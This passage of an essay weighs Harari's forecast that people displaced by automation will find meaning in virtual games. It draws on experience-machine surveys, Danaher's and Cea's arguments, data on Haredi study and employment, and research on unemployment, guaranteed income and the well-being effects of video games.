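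Danaher also doubts that refusing the machine shows how much people value reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent of the people in a test by the philosopher Dan Weijers refused to plug in, as did 71 percent in a test by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. But they may have refused because they preferred the life they already had. Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher at Duke University, tested this by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave.

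The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of people in De Brigard's study chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real lives. That fell to 13 percent if a maximum-security prison awaited them, and was exactly half if they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is virtual. His chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds the example of people who find meaning in the online world Second Life.

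People may have a good reason for that attachment. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, mentions the philosopher Basil Smith's suggestion that they want to keep their existing relationships. The taxi driver might refuse to give up his game for the same reason, which would have little to do with the game's fantasy content.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked people to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed his time in the machine far more. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 54.5 percent of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine. Only 16 percent of 79 people had said they would enter the machine in Nozick's original scenario.

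Rowland noticed that Weijers had made the machine much more pleasant than reality, and ran the test again with the two lives equally happy. This time 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more enjoyable.

These small surveys suggest that most people value contact with reality but would trade it for enough enjoyment. This supports Harari's forecast, because people with dull or miserable lives might well choose a virtual one. It gives much less support to his claim that they would lose nothing important. The people in Weijers's and Rowland's surveys were also judging what was best for Boris, not what would make his life meaningful, and philosophers usually treat these as different questions.

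The majority that Nozick relied on may not last. Weijers told Rodley in 2024 that close to half of the students he had surveyed would connect to the machine. He thinks younger people are more used to virtual reality, though a change in what people are used to wouldn't settle what is good for them.

### How the three would judge the driver

The dragon, the treasure and the castle are invented, and killing the dragon makes nobody safer. But Danaher, drawing on the philosophers Philip Brey and John Searle, points out that some things need no particular physical form. Money on a computer is still money, for example, even though a simulated apple isn't an apple. By the same reasoning, the driver's position as team leader is as real as the chairmanship of a chess club, and so are his promises to his teammates, the skill he has acquired and his friendship with the woman whose father died.

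Cea and colleagues quote Harari's statement in the Guardian that "meaning is generated by imagining rather than by working". If he means this literally, the driver's life is meaningful because he and his teammates treat it as meaningful, and the invented dragon matters as much as the real, grieving friend. That is hard to accept. If the friend turned out to be a computer program that felt nothing, the driver would probably feel a loss and think that the friendship had been missing something all along. Harari's theory does not explain why he would be right to think so.

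Danaher can explain it, because he thinks a meaningful life must do some good as well as feel worthwhile. He would give the driver credit for the friendship, the teaching and the skill. He would be less happy if the game's designers kept the driver playing with endless small rewards. Danaher takes seriously the philosopher Nolen Gertz's warning that technology can make people passive and lead them to follow values others have chosen. He also admits that harm inside a simulation is often trivial, since a dead character can return from a backup copy. This makes the driver's courage against the dragon somewhat less significant, but doesn't diminish his kindness.

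By Nozick's standard, the driver is really doing what he wants if he wants to lead a good team and win a difficult game, but he is only having the experience if he wants to save a kingdom. Nozick's complaint about a man-made reality still applies to the hours he spends in the game. Chalmers replies that cities are largely man-made too, but Rodley finds this insufficient, because people in a city can still see the sky and their city still affects the physical world. The driver used to affect that world every day by taking people to hospital or to the airport. He might reasonably miss being needed, even if he enjoys the game more than driving.

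### Buen vivir

Cea and colleagues accept that people can live meaningful lives without paid work, but they reject Danaher's virtual version. They draw on *buen vivir*, or "good living", an idea that Latin American thinkers have developed from several Indigenous traditions. It means living in harmony with oneself, other people and nature, which has value apart from its usefulness to humans.

They first complain that Danaher's utopia is too vague. He allows it to include games played in the physical world without computers, so it is hard to tell apart from a life of leisure, or from the utopia of games that Suits had already described. They therefore direct their three arguments against a life centred on computer simulations.

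They argue that automation will already do some environmental damage, and that virtual worlds would add to it through their data centres and equipment. This is true, but it applies to any pastime that uses energy or materials. The driver may do less damage at his computer than by flying abroad for a holiday. To settle the question, they would have to compare the damage from virtual worlds with the damage from what people would otherwise do.

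Cea and colleagues are more convincing about relationships. People who meet only through computers depend on equipment that can fail and that some can't afford. They miss touch and much of each other's body language, and companies may be monitoring what they say. Cea and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, it is better to meet face to face. But other things are often not equal. The driver's closest friends, for example, may live in five different countries. Rodley describes people who use the virtual meeting place VRChat to talk about traumas and break-ups, and one user who became more comfortable with their own identity there. People like these may not be able to replace an online friendship with one in person.

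Finally, Cea and colleagues fear that life in simulations would cut people off from nature, which they consider essential to a meaningful life. Rodley replies to worries of this kind that people in virtual worlds would still depend on food, electricity and their own bodies, so they would have reason to protect the world outside. But he concedes that people who love virtual forests might not come to love real ones. How much this matters for the driver depends on how he spends the rest of his time, including whether he still has the allotment.

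None of these arguments is against games as such. Cea and colleagues say that a utopia of games without computers might be a good candidate. Their best example of a life with a purpose other than a salary is *thakhi*, or "communal path", a custom of the Aymara people of Bolivia. Over a lifetime, each person takes on positions of growing responsibility, perhaps beginning with help at the school and later leading a ceremonial dance group or giving a banquet for the whole community. The path has levels, as a game does, but people rise by serving neighbours they continue to live among.

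The taxi driver also rose by looking after other people. But his position depends on a company that can close the game whenever it stops making money. He and his friends could move to another game together, but they would lose the ranks and reputations they had spent years earning.

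## Do people who live without jobs find meaning, and do games supply it?

Harari's main evidence that people can live well without jobs comes from the Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, and doesn't involve computers. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time instead of working. In a passage of *21 Lessons* that Rosen quotes, Harari writes that about half of Haredi men never work, yet they report higher life satisfaction than any other section of Israeli society. He attributes this to strong communities and the deep meaning they find in scripture and ritual. He suggests that people may come to see them as a model for the future "rather than a fossil from the past".

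Harari gives the example in his discussion of basic income. According to Basic Income Earth Network's *Review of "21 Lessons for the 21st Century" by Yuval Noah Harari*, he thinks an income alone won't make people happy, and that they will also need satisfying things to do, from civic engagement to sport. Bloomberg Businessweek's 2020 article *In a Post-Work World, Israel's Ultra-Orthodox Point the Way* quotes him calling the Haredim "the most successful experiment so far" in living contentedly after work.

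### How satisfied are the Haredim?

Bloomberg Businessweek supported Harari's remark with a government survey in which 98 percent of Haredim said they were satisfied with their lives. But The Jewish Chronicle's *91% of Israelis are satisfied with their lives, survey shows* (2025) gives the 2024 figure as 91 percent for the whole population and 92 percent for Jews, so the Haredi lead on this question is small.

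The groups differ more clearly on other questions. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2022* (Malach and Cahaner, 2022) cites the official 2021 Social Survey, in which 61 percent of Haredim put their satisfaction with life at the highest level, compared with 24 percent of other Jews. Haredim were also more likely to call their emotional state "very good" (82 percent against 58). Fewer of them reported feeling lonely (18 percent against 32) or depressed (29 against 45), even though more had trouble covering their household expenses.

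Gilad Malach, who co-wrote that report, doubts that such answers are reliable. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that when outsiders ask Haredim whether they are satisfied, "they see themselves as obliged to say they are." A survey can't show how much this inflates the figures. Students were less positive about their own yeshivas, the academies where unmarried men study. Malchi (2024), in *From the Yeshiva World to the Practical World*, surveyed 530 yeshiva students aged 17 to 23. About half were very satisfied with their yeshiva, and 27 percent had difficulties with their studies.

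A more serious problem for Harari is that the 2021 figures cover women as well as men. That year 78 percent of working-age Haredi women and 51 percent of the men had jobs, so the survey describes a devout, fairly poor community in which roughly two-thirds of working-age adults worked. It doesn't show whether the men who study are happier than the men who work, which is the comparison Harari needs.

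His statement that half the men "never work" is also an exaggeration. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, put the employment rate of Haredi men at 53 percent in 2025, compared with 86 percent for other Jewish men. The other 47 percent of Haredi men had no job at the time, but some will find one later. Regev and Miletzky say that many Haredi men start work relatively late, after years of study. In Malchi's survey, 52 percent of students at mainstream yeshivas expected most of their peers not to stay in religious study for many years after marrying.

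Still, the way of life persists. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, report that the men's employment rate has barely changed in ten years. The number of full-time students rose by 83 percent between 2013 and 2023, to 169,366, much faster than the Haredi population, and they think more generous state support is probably the reason. Regev and Miletzky found that men's employment has fallen by two percentage points since 2023. They attribute this to the war economy and to the dispute over conscripting Haredi men, which may have encouraged young men to stay in the yeshivas.

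### What the study hall provides

A Haredi student doesn't have the kind of leisure that Harari's useless class would have. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, he may spend 12 hours a day reading and debating ancient texts. He has a timetable, study partners and teachers, and he believes that God wants him to be there. He can also gain status by excelling. Malchi writes that outstanding students get better marriage matches, desirable religious jobs and sometimes generous help from the bride's parents towards an apartment.

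The wider community helps too. Cahaner and Malach report that 40 percent of Haredim volunteer, compared with 23 percent of other Jews, and that families short of money often turn to interest-free community loan funds. In JNS's *Why are the ultra-Orthodox the happiest group in Israel?*, the researcher Nitsa Kasir adds that Haredim compare themselves mostly with one another, because their community is closed. A man with little money feels less poor when his neighbours are poor too. Living among its own kind might help a useless class in the same way, but only if its members ignored the people who owned the machines. Most Haredim avoid television and many restrict their internet use, whereas a population that spent its days online would see rich people constantly.

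Harari writes that Haredi families don't lack the basic necessities of life. This is true of most of them, but 33 percent of Haredi families were poor in 2023, compared with 14 percent of other Jewish families, and a quarter of Haredi households had trouble securing enough decent food in 2024. *Quality of Life Among Israel's Population Groups* (Kasir and Romanov, 2024) reports that 53 percent of Haredim who needed dental care in 2013 went without it because of the cost, compared with 32 percent of other Jews who needed it.

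Kasir and Romanov call Haredi poverty "mostly the outcome of conscious choice", and they think this is why poor Haredim neglect their health less than poor people usually do. If they are right, the Haredim are weak evidence of how people who lose their jobs to machines would fare. A man can be proud of being poor if he gave up a salary for something he values more, but a cashier whose job has disappeared did not make that choice.

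But the choice is less free than this suggests. Malchi says some students who cannot or do not want to devote themselves to study have to stay anyway, because their community sees no other path as legitimate. Yossi Levi, who grew up Haredi and became an army major, told Bloomberg Businessweek, "There is no choice in Haredi society."

The law has also pushed men towards study. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Workforce Participation of Haredi Yeshiva Students Under the Exemption Age* describes the arrangement that applied until recently, under which a Haredi man could avoid military service by studying full time until he was 26. He had to promise not to work before he was 22, and after that he could work only if he was married and only outside his 40 or 45 weekly hours of study.

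Young men who study in a kollel, an academy for married students, also have less financial incentive to work than other Jewish husbands. According to *Is It Worthwhile for Haredi Kollel Students to Join the Labor Market*, one who takes a job earns 7,681 shekels a month on average, but his household gives up 4,325 shekels through lost income and new expenses. His job raises the household's disposable income by about 40 percent, compared with 94 percent for a husband's job in other Jewish households.

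Amiram Gonen found that about two-thirds of Haredi men in Stamford Hill, London, earn a living while continuing some religious study. He calls the community "a society of learners and earners". London's Haredim share most of the beliefs of Israeli Haredim, so faith alone doesn't explain why so many Israeli Haredi men go without jobs. *Between Torah Learning and Wage Earning* suggests that if Israel changed its conscription law, Hasidic men there might quickly leave the kollel for work.

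Finally, other people's work supports the Haredi men who don't have jobs. Regev and Miletzky report that 81 percent of Haredi women had jobs in 2025. They also earned more per hour than Haredi men, which isn't true of women in any other group in Israel. Most of the rest of Haredi families' income comes from the state, and so from other people's taxes. If machines took the wives' jobs as well, a family would lose its main earner. The Haredim show that some men can live contentedly without a wage while their wives and fellow citizens work, but not what would happen if nobody's work were wanted.

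Rosen was glad to see Harari find something good in Orthodox Judaism, but he points out that many Orthodox Jews are not suited to a life of study and that closed communities work well only for some people. His objection applies with more force to a whole population. A society that offered everyone only one kind of purpose would leave many people miserable, even if those who took to it were very happy.

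### People who lose their jobs

Most people without work are very different from Talmud students. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. The average unemployed person was about half a standard deviation more distressed than the average employed person, and more distressed than roughly 70 percent of employed people. About 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of employed people.

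Studies that followed people over time indicated that unemployment itself causes distress, as did studies of factory closures, where workers lost their jobs whatever their state of mind. Unhappy people may also be more likely to lose their jobs, but this explains only part of the difference in distress between people with and without work. Unemployment hurt men and manual workers most.

Part of the harm seems to come from losing income. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did less damage in countries with good unemployment protection, which gives Harari some grounds for hope, since he assumes that people without work would be fed. A useless class that included most of the population might also feel less shame than an unemployed person does now. But the social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides money, a job structures people's day, brings them into contact with people outside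 the family, and gives them a shared purpose, a social position and a reason to be active. A monthly payment provides none of these things, while a kollel provides all of them without paying a proper wage, which may explain how its students escape the usual effects of having no job.

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested what people do with such a payment. They chose 1,000 low-income Americans at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked about an hour and twenty minutes less a week than the others and spent most of that time on leisure. They did not retrain in significant numbers or find better jobs. In a companion study of their health, the payments reduced stress, but the benefit faded after the first year.

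This trial is weak evidence about a world without work, because the payments were temporary and too small to replace most salaries, and most participants kept their jobs. But it counts against the hope that people with a little more money and time will naturally turn to study or grand projects. Participants mostly took some time off, which is reasonable, but the trial doesn't show what they would do with forty free hours a week.

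### Have games drawn men out of work?

In his critique for the IEET, Danaher mentioned research by the economist Erik Hurst as a sign that Harari's forecast was more than speculation. Hurst published the research in 2017 with Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils and Kerwin Charles as *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*. Between 2000 and 2015, the hours worked by American men aged 21 to 30 who were not students fell by about 12 percent, compared with about 8 percent for men aged 31 to 55. Time-use diaries showed that the younger men spent much of their extra leisure on video games and other recreational computing.

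This doesn't prove that games were the cause, since men with less work have more time to play. To separate cause from effect, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people normally divide additional free time. Young men's gaming had grown by more than their extra leisure could explain, so the economists inferred that games had improved and made free time more attractive. They calculated that this had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 percent. That would account for 38 to 79 percent of the difference between the declines in younger and older men's hours, but no more than a quarter of the younger men's total decline.

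The estimate assumes that young men played more because games got better. They may also have played more because gaming had become more socially acceptable, or because their friends had started. The economist Gray Kimbrough was among those who doubted that games were drawing men out of jobs. Men could have been out of work first, because of the weak labour market after the 2008 financial crisis, and then played games to fill the time.

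Either explanation fits part of Harari's forecast, because he only says that people without work will play. Aguiar and colleagues also noted that young men reported in surveys that they had become happier over the period, although they were working less. But many of those without jobs lived with their parents, so they too relied on someone else's wages. Men who are content living with their parents at 25 may also not be content there at 45.

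### Does playing make people better off?

Studies of gaming and well-being usually compare people who play a lot with people who play a little, which makes it hard to tell whether games make people unhappy or unhappy people turn to games. Consoles were scarce in Japan during the pandemic, and shops held lotteries for the right to buy a Nintendo Switch or a PlayStation 5, so chance largely decided who got one. Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used these lotteries to separate cause from effect in *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*, comparing winners with losers among 8,192 entrants.

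Winning a Switch lottery reduced psychological distress by about 0.2 standard deviations. Winning a PlayStation lottery reduced it by about 0.1 and raised life satisfaction by about 0.2. Winners played for about half an hour more a day. Some winners didn't end up with a console, and some losers got one elsewhere, so Egami and colleagues also estimated the effect of owning one because of the lottery. They estimated that owning a Switch reduced distress by 0.6 standard deviations, about as large as the average difference between employed and unemployed people in Paul and Moser's analysis, and that owning a PlayStation reduced it by 0.12.

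This is good evidence that games can benefit people, and better than anything Harari had in 2017. But the people in the study wanted a console enough to enter a lottery for one, and they were living through a pandemic that had closed off many other pleasures. Egami and colleagues think the benefits might be smaller in normal times. The benefits also shrank when people played more than three hours a day. Only about 7 percent of the lottery entrants were unemployed. Egami and colleagues say their results can't be used to predict what would happen if someone who had rarely played suddenly began playing extremely long hours, which is close to what Harari imagines for the useless class.

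Later work is less encouraging, though it doesn't contradict the lottery study outright. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) used Nintendo's records of how long 703 American adults had played. People who had played more in the previous two weeks were no happier, no more satisfied and no less depressed than people who had played less. An earlier study, *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, followed players of seven games for six weeks, with much the same result.

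Ballou and colleagues say they found no evidence of an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. Their players were mostly casual, and more than half hadn't played a Nintendo game in the previous two weeks. The records also left out games from other publishers. The two results can both be true, because getting a console you badly want may cheer you up even if an extra hour on one you have owned for years makes little difference.

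Players' well-being did vary with whether they thought gaming helped or interfered with the rest of their lives, including their work, friendships and daily routines. The questionnaire was new and untested, and cheerful people may judge their hobbies more kindly. But the finding fits Danaher's suspicion that games have done people good as one part of a fuller life.

None of this research measures meaning directly. Life satisfaction is a person's overall verdict on how life is going, mood is how they feel at the moment, and meaning concerns whether what they do seems worthwhile. The three often differ. A father who is up all night with a sick child may be in a terrible mood and have no doubt that he is doing something worthwhile, while a pleasant evening of *Mario Kart* may not seem worthwhile at all. Psychologists treat the difference as real, and Russo-Netzer and Bergman's *Prioritizing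 Patterns and Life Satisfaction among Ultra-Orthodox Jews* distinguishes people who organise their lives around pleasant experiences from people who organise them around meaningful ones. The Israeli figures cover satisfaction and loneliness, but the Haredim's own accounts of why they study leave little doubt that they find meaning in it. The gaming studies show that play can make people feel better, but they don't test Harari's claim that it could give people something to live for.

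The players in Japan and America were also using ordinary screens rather than the three-dimensional worlds that Harari predicted. Egami and colleagues put the number of people who play video games at nearly three billion, and very few of them wear a headset. By 2025, almost a decade after the first modern headsets went on sale, only about 2% of users of Steam, the largest store for computer games, had one. People with time to fill were spending it on phones, televisions and laptops. Harari seems to have noticed this, since the technology that worried him in 2026 was the AI companion, which doesn't need a virtual world.
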